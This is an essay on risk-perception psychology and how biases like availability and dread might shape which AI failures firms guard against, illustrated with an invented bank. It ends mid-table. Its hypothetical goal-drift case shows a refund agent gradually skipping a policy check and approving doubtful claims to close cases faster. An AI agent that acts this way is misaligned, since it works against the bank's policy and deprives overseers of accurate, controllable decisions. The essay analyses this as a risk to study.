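# How risk-perception biases shape which AI failures organizations guard against

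## Perceived risk, expected harm and the AI failures at issue

Risk perception is the field of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and how closely their judgments match recorded harm. Much of it goes back to the 1970s, when Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues at Decision Research, a research group in Eugene, Oregon, asked students and local residents to estimate how many Americans die of various diseases, accidents and disasters. Their estimates differed from the statistics, and different groups made similar mistakes.

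Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence have to make similar judgments. An AI system can cause harm in many distinct ways, or failure modes, and no organization has the money or staff to guard fully against all of them, so each has to decide which failures deserve safeguards. A safeguard is anything an organization does to make a failure less likely or less harmful, including tests, filters, access limits, monitoring, staff and insurance.

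A common claim is that firms predictably guard too much against vivid harms and too little against diffuse or new ones. One vivid harm is toxic output, which is abusive, hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful content from an AI system. One new harm is goal drift, in which an AI agent gradually departs from the goal it received over a long task. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions.

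### Two ways to size a risk

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, whatever its measured harm. Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome times the harm that outcome would do, summed over all the outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a year, and each costs a customer 200 dollars on average. The expected harm is 200,000 dollars a year. A fault that has a one-in-500 chance of happening in any year and would cost 100 million dollars has the same expected harm. The two would feel very different to the people who run the chatbot, because complaints about wrong answers arrive every day and the large fault has probably never occurred.

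Expected harm includes harm to people outside the firm. Private loss is the part the firm itself pays for, through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or repairs. If a customer loses 200 dollars to a wrong answer and never complains, that loss counts toward the expected harm but may add nothing to the private loss.

Deciding whether people overweight a risk requires a measure to compare their judgment with. They overweight the risk when they treat it as larger, relative to other risks, than it is by that measure, and underweight it when they treat it as smaller. Suppose a manager rates toxic output three times as dangerous as wrong answers, when the expected harm from wrong answers is twice as large. If the measure is expected harm, the manager overweights toxic output sixfold relative to wrong answers. If the measure is private loss, the same manager might be right, provided that one abusive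 message would drive away more customers than a thousand inconspicuous wrong answers.

### Judged and actual causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) measured people's judgments against official US death statistics for 41 causes, from botulism to heart disease. They gave 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

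People could generally pick the deadlier cause when it killed at least twice as many as the other. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose it. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as stroke, which is wrong by a factor of about 46. They also placed tornadoes ahead of asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. The League members chose correctly a little more often than the students (77 percent of the time against 71), but their estimates of the ratios were not significantly better.

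The researchers could not tell from a paired comparison which of the two causes of death people had misjudged, so they asked another group of students to estimate the death tolls directly. They told some of the students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the toll of each of the other 40 causes. The researchers also counted the deaths reported in 184 days of Eugene's daily newspaper from 1975.

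| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

Overall, the students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which Lichtenstein and her colleagues called the primary bias. They also found a secondary bias, a tendency to judge some causes far more frequent than others that kill about as many people. For example, homicide was rarer than suicide, but the students thought it was more common, and the newspaper reported it almost ten times as often and gave it 15 times the space. Across the causes of death, those with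 more newspaper coverage tended to get higher estimates, even after the researchers adjusted for the primary bias (a correlation of about .6, where 1 would be a perfect match).

A later count added a second newspaper, from Massachusetts, with a similar slant. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that with actual deaths held constant, people's estimates correlated at .89 and .85 with the deaths reported in the two newspapers. They caution that public opinion may also shape coverage, since editors may print what readers already think is important. Coverage also cannot fully explain the estimates, because the Eugene newspaper reported no deaths from botulism, yet the students overestimated them almost 200-fold.

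Explaining the bias to people did little to correct it. In a final experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed participants pairs that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with those students' answers, and asked for better ones. Half of the participants also read an explanation, with worked examples, of how publicity and vividness distort such judgments. Those who read the explanation improved on the earlier answers 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for those who did not.

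### The availability heuristic

The Oregon group's favored explanation was the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People who use it judge an event to be frequent or likely if they can easily recall or imagine instances of it. The shortcut often works because common events are usually easier to recall, but it misleads when a risk comes to mind for some other reason. Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind because it is recent, vivid or much discussed.

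Slovic and colleagues give the example of earthquake insurance, which many people buy just after a quake and fewer buy as memories fade. Discussing a risk can also make it seem more likely. An engineer who lists the ways radioactive waste might escape from a salt bed, to show that each is improbable, may leave the audience thinking that a surprising number of things could go wrong.

Availability also affects how people judge risks that nobody mentions. In one experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason accounted for. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8 percent to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. If they had noticed what was missing, their figure for "other" should have risen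 to about 47 percent, but it rose only to 14. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better, giving 21.5 percent when the figure should have been 44. A company that works from a list of known AI failures is in a similar position with failures the list leaves out. The experiment is more direct evidence that people neglect new harms than the estimates of death tolls are.

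Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, point out that the primary bias in those estimates may need no special psychological cause. Any noisy set of estimates regresses toward the mean, which makes rare causes look overestimated and common ones underestimated. If noise produces the pattern, it should reverse when one starts from the estimates and asks what the true figures were. It did reverse in their own data, which used German statistics. Among the risks that people had judged to be rare, the true figures tended to be higher than the estimates. They conclude that noise explains a substantial part of the error, but not all of it.

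They also tested different versions of availability. One counts the cases a person can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Another relies on ease of recall, and one stand-in for this was how often the print media mention a risk. Recall from people's own circles predicted judgments well across causes of death, cancers and infections, whereas media mentions did well only for cancers. A model that left out availability and assumed only roughly correct knowledge plus regression fitted about equally well overall. However, it could not predict the majority errors, which occurred in 199 of 736 pairs. The recall model correctly predicted 162 of these 199, but it also predicted a majority error in 74 pairs where most people had chosen correctly.

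For AI failures, the better-supported concern is that people rank particular dangers in the wrong order. It would be unsafe to argue that they exaggerate a danger simply because it is rare. The memories that mislead a manager may come from a neighboring firm or a former job as much as from the news.

### Experts, the public and nuclear power

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service club called the Active Club, and risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts thought nuclear power was much less risky than the other groups did,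 but they were more worried about surgery, X-rays, swimming and non-nuclear electric power.

The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed the death estimates closely, with a correlation of .92. The correlations for the three lay groups were between .50 and .62.

The experts seem to have used "risk" to mean annual deaths, while lay people also considered traits of a hazard such as how much dread it inspires, and how much harm it could do in a bad year. Their disagreement shows that the public was wrong only if annual deaths are the right measure. Almost 40 percent of lay people expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment from 1975, had estimated that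 the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the following year, or about 0.002 expected deaths a year.

Measured against that figure, the public greatly overweighted the risk of nuclear power. But the figure came from models and expert judgment, not from a count of deaths, and later official reviewers were certain that the study had understated its margins of error, though they could not tell by how much. Slovic and colleagues therefore don't say whether the public or the experts judged the risk better. They argue that vivid images can inflate the public's fears, and that limited imagination can equally keep experts from seeing how a system might fail.

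Later work has also weakened the idea of a general gap between experts and the public. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found only one earlier study that had tested how accurately both groups estimated the size of risks, and its experts were a mixed set of 15 people. The 2002 paper also compared insurance underwriters with students and found that both groups ranked lethal events quite well. A firm therefore has little reason to assume that its specialists avoid the errors other people make.

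### A bank with six ways to fail

In an invented example, a retail bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions and an AI agent that handles refunds and account changes. The bank is a deployer, meaning that it uses AI in its own work. The company that built the underlying model is the developer, and it supplies the same model to many other firms. Six failure modes concern the bank.

| Failure mode | What it could look like at the bank |
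|---|---|
| Toxic output | The chatbot answers a complaint about a fee with a racial insult. |
| Discriminatory decisions | The agent turns down refunds more often for customers with foreign names. |
| Leaks of private data | The chatbot shows one customer another customer's balance. |
| Wrong answers | The chatbot tells a customer that a loan has no early repayment charge, and it has one. |
| Goal drift | The agent starts out applying the refund policy and ends up approving whatever closes a case fastest. |
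| Fault in a shared model | A defective update makes the agents at hundreds of firms block valid payments on the same morning. |

Goal drift is the hardest of these to picture. The bank instructs its agent to refund customers who qualify under the policy. The agent works through a long queue, where each closed case counts as progress. After several hundred cases, it begins to skip a check that slows it down, and later it approves doubtful claims because refusals lead to more messages. No single decision looks alarming, and customers seldom complain about receiving money they weren't due. Evidence is needed to establish how often real agents behave like this.

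The shared fault could cause harm on a larger scale than the others. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Firms that all depend on one model have a similar weakness. It is the only item on the bank's list with an obvious route to catastrophic harm, meaning more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in damage. A fault that froze payments at thousands of banks and shops for weeks, and cost their customers and suppliers 150 billion dollars, would meet that threshold.

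The common claim predicts that this bank will have too many safeguards against the racial insult and too few against the drifting agent and the shared fault. This prediction assumes both that people at the bank misjudge how large these risks are and that their misjudgments determine what the bank tests, monitors and pays for. The Oregon studies are relevant only to the first assumption, because their participants estimated deaths and rated hazards but did not divide a budget. The bank's spending may also not follow its managers' perception of risk. They might fear an abusive chatbot most and still spend more on data protection because the law requires it. Or they might fully understand the shared fault and leave it alone because most of the damage would fall on other people.

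## Rating each failure on the traits that make a risk feel large

Researchers use the psychometric paradigm to predict which dangers will feel large. They ask people to rate many hazards on many traits, then find which traits go with perceived risk. The method began as a response to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 used accident and economic data to infer what risks society accepts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, summarize his conclusion that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Starr assumed that society had found a nearly ideal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. Slovic and his colleagues doubted this, so they asked people directly.

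### From ratings to a map of hazards

The method starts with a list. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, chose 30 activities and technologies and asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the risks and benefits of each. They also collected ratings on nine traits:

- whether people face the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
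- how well the people exposed to the risk know it
- how well science knows it
- whether the people exposed can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely its consequences are to be fatal

Averaging everyone's answers produces a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each trait. Many of the columns overlap. Slovic and his coauthors note that hazards people consider voluntary also tend to strike them as controllable and well known, and that hazards that seem to threaten future generations also tend to look catastrophic. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces such overlapping columns with a few underlying ones, called factors. With two factors, it looks for numbers that make this formula fit the table as closely as possible:

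rating of hazard i on trait j ≈ (aⱼ × Dᵢ) + (bⱼ × Uᵢ)

Dᵢ and Uᵢ are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The loadings aⱼ and bⱼ measure how strongly the trait goes with each factor. Ratings are in standard deviations above or below the trait's average. Suppose a hazard scores 1.5 on the first factor and −0.5 on the second, and the trait "catastrophic" has loadings of 0.8 and 0.1. The formula predicts that people will rate the hazard (0.8 × 1.5) + (0.1 × −0.5) = 1.15 standard deviations more catastrophic than average.

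Researchers name each factor by looking at which traits have high loadings on it and choosing a label that seems to fit. They called one factor dread, because it combines fear with traits such as being uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. They called the other unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) plots hazards as points on a map with these two factors as its axes. A course handout based on it, from Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, lists nuclear power as high in dread and X-rays as low. It lists genetically engineered food as high in unknown risk and bees as low.

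Among lay people, a hazard's place on the map predicted its perceived risk quite well, and dread mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic and colleagues report that lay and expert groups produced similar maps, although several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Splitting nuclear power into narrower hazards, such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents, barely changed the structure, which is encouraging for rating separate AI failures instead of AI as a whole. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995) later extended the approach from human health risks to environmental risks.

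### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

The map also helps explain why the number of deaths is a poor guide to how people react to an accident. Some analysts had proposed measuring an accident's harm to society as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. If α is above 1, one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total toll. With α at 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as about 251, while 100 accidents that each kill one person count as 100 in total.

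The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, so this formula gives it a cost of zero whatever the value of α. But it badly damaged the whole nuclear power industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the formula leaves out what people learn from an accident about possible future trouble. Slovic also writes in *Perception of risk* that a small accident with a poorly understood technology can signal worse to come.

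The same could happen at the bank. If its AI agent pays a customer 40 dollars for reasons nobody can explain, managers might suspend every agent they run. A much more expensive leak caused by an employee typing the wrong email address might lead only to a reminder to check addresses. Suspending every agent would be sensible if the fault behind the payment could be present in all of them, but may be excessive otherwise.

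### How people rate the risks of AI

The largest recent test of the method is the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) asked 1,506 people how risky or safe these things are, and another 2,360 to rate them on the nine traits. Each person saw only part of the list, so about 150 people judged the risk of each item. A model based on the nine traits predicted 81.8 percent of the variance in the average risk ratings of items that had not been used to fit it.

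The two-factor map fit less well. Two components accounted for almost 80 percent of the variance in the trait ratings, and the first accounted for most of that. It resembled dread and had a correlation of .82 with perceived risk. The second did not match the old unknown factor, because newness and being unknown to the people exposed were related at least as strongly to the first component as to the second.

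Hussain and colleagues also predicted perceived risk better by adding a model of word associations, built from the words people think of when they read a cue word. This raised the explained variance to 91 percent, partly by capturing emotional tone and how common a word is. The name of a failure may therefore affect how risky it seems. Most bank employees probably have few associations with "goal drift" and many with "racist chatbot." The norms can't be used to test this because they treat AI as a single item, and the researchers finished collecting the ratings in October 2022, just before the public launch of ChatGPT.

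Two German surveys are more specific. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the public to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, on scales later converted to a range of −100 to 100. The average risk rating was 34.7. People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (68.4), AI supervising their private lives (67.1) and AI determining warfare (66.4).

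It is unclear what these risk ratings measure. The statement that AI "destroys humanity" received 42.3, almost the same as the statement that it decides who gets an important loan (42.1). If people had rated only the size of the harm, the end of humanity should have come first by a wide margin. They don't seem to have rated expected harm either, because their risk ratings were not significantly correlated with how likely they thought the statements were (.15). But the more useful an outcome seemed, the less risky people thought it was (a correlation of −.52). If employees at the bank judge the same way, an agent that saves them hours of work may also seem safer to them.

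The second survey, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany.

| Statement about AI in ten years | Experts' risk rating | Public's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything about me | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| Supervises our private life | 64.7 | 67.1 |
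| Can no longer be controlled by humans | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| Destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Independently drives automobiles | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The experts saw less risk on average, but the difference is small next to the disagreement within each group. The test statistic that Brauner and colleagues report implies that expertise explains only about 2 percent of the variance in people's average risk ratings. The experts were more worried than the public about some things, such as an AI that knows everything about them. When the experts judged AI's overall value, benefits counted about three times as much as risks, compared with about twice as much for the public.

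Both groups rated the risk of AI beyond human control well above their own average, even though the experts thought it unlikely to happen. Neither survey asked about dread or newness, so the ratings show which outcomes worry people but not which traits cause the worry.

### When a new failure alarms people and when they miss it

Unfamiliar hazards tend to feel riskier in the classic psychometric studies, yet firms are often said to neglect new AI failures. Both can be true, because the studies give people a list of hazards to rate, while managers often have to think of the hazards themselves. Novelty can make a failure more alarming, but only to people who have heard of it or imagined it.

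In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with 960 people in the United States. They wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, illustrating 12 failure modes. Half of the participants read only how someone was using the chatbot, then described something that could go wrong. The most common answers were poor or unsatisfactory output (27.8 percent) and hallucination, meaning made-up information (26.7 percent). Few people mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, although both are common in public reports of AI incidents.

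The other half also read what went wrong and judged how likely it was. They tended to rate failures in how people use AI as the most likely. For example, everyone who read about students secretly using the chatbot to write their essays thought this was very likely. So the failures people think of most readily are not always the ones they consider most likely after reading about them.

The scenarios may have exaggerated this difference. In most of them, participants imagined themselves as the user, which could have kept them from thinking of users as a source of harm. Also, 93 percent of the participants already used generative AI, and people with less experience might notice other things. The survey supports the general pattern, but it doesn't show that people overlook goal drift, which was not among the 12 failure modes.

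Naming a risk may also increase concern about it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people in the United States, nearly all of them students and most in computer or data science. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average concern about 12 named risks was 3.70. When they judged ten AI applications that involved such risks without naming them, the average was 2.98. Concern about privacy was 3.98, but concern about a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits was 3.14. The two questions are not quite equivalent, since someone can worry about privacy in general and still have good reason to trust a particular device.

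Wording could affect how risky a failure seems to the bank's employees. Suppose they rate toxic output and goal drift from 1 to 7 for dread and unfamiliarity. Half read a technical description of goal drift: "over long sessions, the agent's decisions diverge from its refund instructions." The other half read that "an AI is out of control and is giving away the bank's money." A weighted average of the two ratings gives a simple forecast of perceived risk.

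| Failure as described | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Forecast if dread has 70% of the weight | Forecast with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Goal drift, technical description | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Goal drift, AI out of control | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The out-of-control version ranks first either way. Toxic output ranks above the technical version only if dread has more than four-sevenths (about 57 percent) of the weight. The finding that dread matters most makes this plausible, but the exact weights would have to come from data.

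The common claim would then be right about employees who know goal drift only as a technical problem or have never heard of it, but wrong about colleagues who think of it as AI escaping human control. Those colleagues might even exaggerate the danger of a few unjustified refunds. The German ratings of uncontrollable AI support the high score for the alarming description. The low score for the technical description is still a guess, because neither German survey included one like it.

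### How far to trust the method

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the method leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained. In his view, novelty has little influence, and dread has a weak influence that researchers have not measured properly. He discounts the many replications of the classic results because almost all of them used the same methodology, which he considers misleading.

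His claim about variance seems to contradict the 81.8 percent in the Basel data, but averaging can explain much of the difference. Suppose the true average ratings of hazards have a variance of 1, disagreement between individuals adds 3, and traits account for 0.8 of the variance between hazards. The traits then explain 0.8 / (1 + 3), or 20 percent, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging over 150 people shrinks the variance from disagreement to 3 / 150 = 0.02, so the same traits explain 0.8 / 1.02, or 78 percent, of the variance in the averaged ratings.

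Traits can therefore predict the average view of a large group well but be a poor guide to the view of the one executive who approves the budget. Averages can also hide a split. If half of the staff rate toxic output 7 and the other half rate it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it 4. In a 1983 analysis described by Slovic and colleagues, Tiemann and Tiemann sorted people into four types. One type focused mainly on benefits and another on risks. A third saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and the fourth thought that whatever was beneficial was also safe. A bank that wants to know how its managers think has to look at their individual answers.

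Another problem, raised by Sjöberg's doubts about dread, is that asking people how much they dread something is close to asking how risky they think it is. A strong correlation between the two answers therefore doesn't prove that dread causes perceived risk. This matters more if the bank hopes to change what people think about a failure by making it seem less dreadful. A forecast is less affected, since a trait can help predict perceived risk without causing it.

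The factors also depend on how researchers ask about hazards. Johnson and Tversky, whose work Slovic and colleagues discuss, had people judge directly how similar pairs of hazards were. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its traits are very different. Johnson and Tversky thought that similarity might explain some reactions to new dangers. For example, after someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods that would be just as easy to tamper with. Similarly, one abusive chatbot might lead a bank to check its other chatbots but ignore its agents. Slovic and colleagues accept that there is no single correct map. A firm would do better to use the trait ratings themselves, because the dread and unknown factors didn't separate cleanly in the Basel data either, and six failure modes are too few for a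 reliable factor analysis.

Surveys of the public are a poor substitute for asking managers. According to Sjöberg, experts see most risks much as the public does but judge the ones they manage to be far smaller. The Oregon group, by contrast, found that experts judge risk mostly by expected deaths. On either view, the people who run the bank's refund agent could rate goal drift low for reasons unrelated to its novelty. They might know that the agent is reliable, or they might be reluctant to doubt their own work, and we couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

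Technical training doesn't clearly help. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, computer and data science students were more concerned about named risks than other students were, but they didn't see significantly more risk in the specific applications and were more willing to adopt them.

### A rating exercise for the bank

The bank could run its own version with 24 employees, 12 who run the chatbot and the agent and 12 who don't.

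1. Each person writes down what could go wrong with each system, alone and before seeing any list. The organizers count how many people name each failure.
2. The organizers describe all six failures in plain language and in the bank's own setting. The setting matters because, as Li and colleagues found, the same kind of error makes people think of wasted time in a trivia quiz and of bodily injury in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy. For goal drift they write both a technical and an alarming version, and give each to half of the people, chosen at random.
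3. Everyone rates the overall risk of each failure from 1 to 7. Only then do they rate its traits, so that questions about dread don't color the overall rating. Five traits are enough: dread, unfamiliarity, lack of control, the number of people one incident could harm, and how long it would take someone to notice.
4. The organizers report the median and the full spread of answers, separately for the people who run the systems and the people who don't.
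5. They write down which failures they expect to get the most attention before they look at any budgets or test plans.

With so few people, only large differences mean much. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 12 has a standard error of about 0.6. Chance could easily produce a half-point gap between the two descriptions of goal drift, but almost never a four-point one.

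The two kinds of results are most useful together. Suppose 20 of the 24 employees mention wrong answers but rate them 3, and 15 mention toxic output and rate it 5. Only two mention goal drift, yet those who read the alarming version rate it 6. The bank could then expect toxic output to get steady attention and wrong answers to seem routine. Goal drift would get little attention until an incident or a news story made people aware of it, when concern might rise quickly.

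The exercise forecasts how much attention each failure will get, but it can't forecast what the bank will spend or show whether a rating of 6 is too high. A failure gets no rating if no employee mentions it and the organizers leave it off the list.

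## Tracing how media, experts and officials enlarge or shrink a risk

A rating exercise records what people think on one day, and what they hear afterwards can change their minds. If the bank's chatbot insults a customer, the complaint might stay in an inbox, or the customer might post a screenshot that reaches a newspaper, the bank's regulator and other banks with chatbots. Researchers call it social amplification when media, experts, officials and institutions make a risk seem larger as they pass on word of it, and attenuation when they make it seem smaller.

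Most of this research builds on a framework that Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and heavy economic losses.

### From an event to its ripples

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. Most people don't experience it themselves, so they depend on how others portray it. Kasperson and colleagues list four features of a portrayal that can enlarge a risk: how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images its words call up. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even if it is balanced. Public disputes between experts can make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.

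Word of the event then passes through what the framework calls amplification stations, which include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups, friends and coworkers. Each station interprets what it receives, drops some parts, adds others and sends on a new version. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate as ten people passed them along.

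Official risk assessors can also enlarge or shrink a risk. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency examined ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The public was already worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded gasoline also exposed many people to the chemical. As a result, reporters and politicians heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not about the risk from the air.

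In the next stage, people interpret the news using mental shortcuts and their own values, and consider what the event might signal about future trouble. Political groups take sides. Some people start to avoid the product or place altogether, which researchers call stigma.

These responses have secondary effects, including lawsuits, higher insurance costs, new rules and lost sales. People react to those as well, so the effects can spread further. For example, Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25 percent. Similarly, if one bank's chatbot insulted customers, other banks could lose business even if their own chatbots had never done so.

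The response to a danger can even increase it. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea that there is a true risk which society then distorts. They argue that technical assessments leave out real consequences, such as lost trust and stricter regulation. This is a good argument about an organization's own losses. If a bank's AI system insults a customer and the public is alarmed, the bank has to pay its lawyers and replace the customers it loses, whether or not the alarm was justified. But those losses don't mean that the insult did the customer any more harm.

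### How a risk stays small

The same stations can also shrink a risk. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are carcinogens sometimes present in peanut butter. These hazards were all well documented in the 1980s, yet the public showed little interest in them. Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody can worry about every danger they encounter, but it becomes harmful when it keeps people from taking precautions they need.

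A hazard can stay hidden because it is familiar. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little public disturbance because people think they understand trains. Personal experience can also reassure people, as it does drivers who have never had a crash. According to the 2022 review, people may also play down a hazard because it threatens values they hold deeply, or because they don't want to think it through. In an experiment cited in the review, people under stress reported less concern about a risk and played it down when they told others about it.

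Research summarized in Kasperson and colleagues' review found that signs of harm from opioids in the US increased for years before 2011, but the public response was muted, which allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency. The research also found that the framework pays too little attention to economic incentives as a cause of attenuation, which is an important gap for anyone applying it to companies.

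Attenuation can happen without anyone hiding anything. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly approves 500 refunds. One in five of the customers tells the bank, the bank reports one in five of those cases to its regulator, and the regulator makes one in five of those public. The public hears about four of the 500 cases. The customers, the bank and the regulator might each have had a reasonable excuse for leaving out the rest, such as the small amounts involved. Kasperson and Kasperson (1996), in *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, emphasize how much the response to a risk depends on how institutions process it.

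### Describing and predicting

The main criticism of the framework is that it describes reactions to a risk better than it predicts them. We can call any rise in concern amplification and any fall attenuation, so no outcome could prove the framework wrong. Its creators wrote in 1988 that only time would tell whether a theory based on it could predict public responses. The 2022 review still called it a framework, not a theory, and acknowledged critics who think it is untestable and useful only after the fact. The opioid researchers found it helpful for organizing the history of the crisis, but they couldn't use it to judge whether society's response was appropriate.

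In a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE, 2001), researchers found the framework useful for raising questions but thought it failed to explain the effects of a varied media. They also found that people combine what experts tell them with personal experience and other sources, rather than passively absorbing it.

*Social amplification of risk* analyzed 128 hazard events and found that amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the risks and events, which suggests that at least some of it is predictable. In research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh, described in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, people thought genetically modified food was riskier and less beneficial when media attention to its risks increased. As coverage declined, the perceived risk seemed to fall again, but the perceived benefits stayed low for at least a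 year.

The bank can use the framework to decide where to look for signs that concern is growing or fading. To test a prediction, it would have to write down in advance which failures it expects media, experts and officials to make seem riskier.

### Who draws attention to the risks of AI

Experts can make a risk prominent before it has harmed anyone. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, people associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. This association became popular after the last quarter of 2014 because of experts' public warnings rather than actual disasters. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end mankind. The secondary effects included new institutes and companies. Twitter users are not typical of the public, however, and are even less typical of bank managers.

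News media don't necessarily determine which risks their readers discuss. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 South Korean news articles about generative AI, published between January 2023 and June 2024 on the country's largest news portal. They also collected 68,393 reader comments, taking up to ten of the best-liked ones under each article. After a language model had sorted both sets of text into topics, they compared the topics with definitions of 22 known risks. Their measure was cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculates how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

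similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and Kim and Jung treated scores of .5 or higher as meaningful. The top five risks in the news all met this threshold: cybersecurity (.576), misuse (.558), industry disruption (.518), governance (.510) and hallucination (.508). In the comments, only misuse (.507) and industry disruption (.506) did. The government's own guidelines gave the most weight to leaks of sensitive information, which ranked fifth in the comments and outside the top five in the news. Many readers were more interested in share prices and smartphones than in any of the risks.

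Kim and Jung conclude that the news media had limited power to amplify risks. However, their scores measure similarity of language, not alarm, and they didn't know what the commenters thought before they read the articles. They acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification.

Coverage also varies between countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to find negative effects of AI in English-language news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found such effects in 12,385 articles and sorted the effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that combines 56 earlier classifications. An article could count toward several categories.

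| Risk category | Share of US articles | Share of UK articles | Share of Indian articles |
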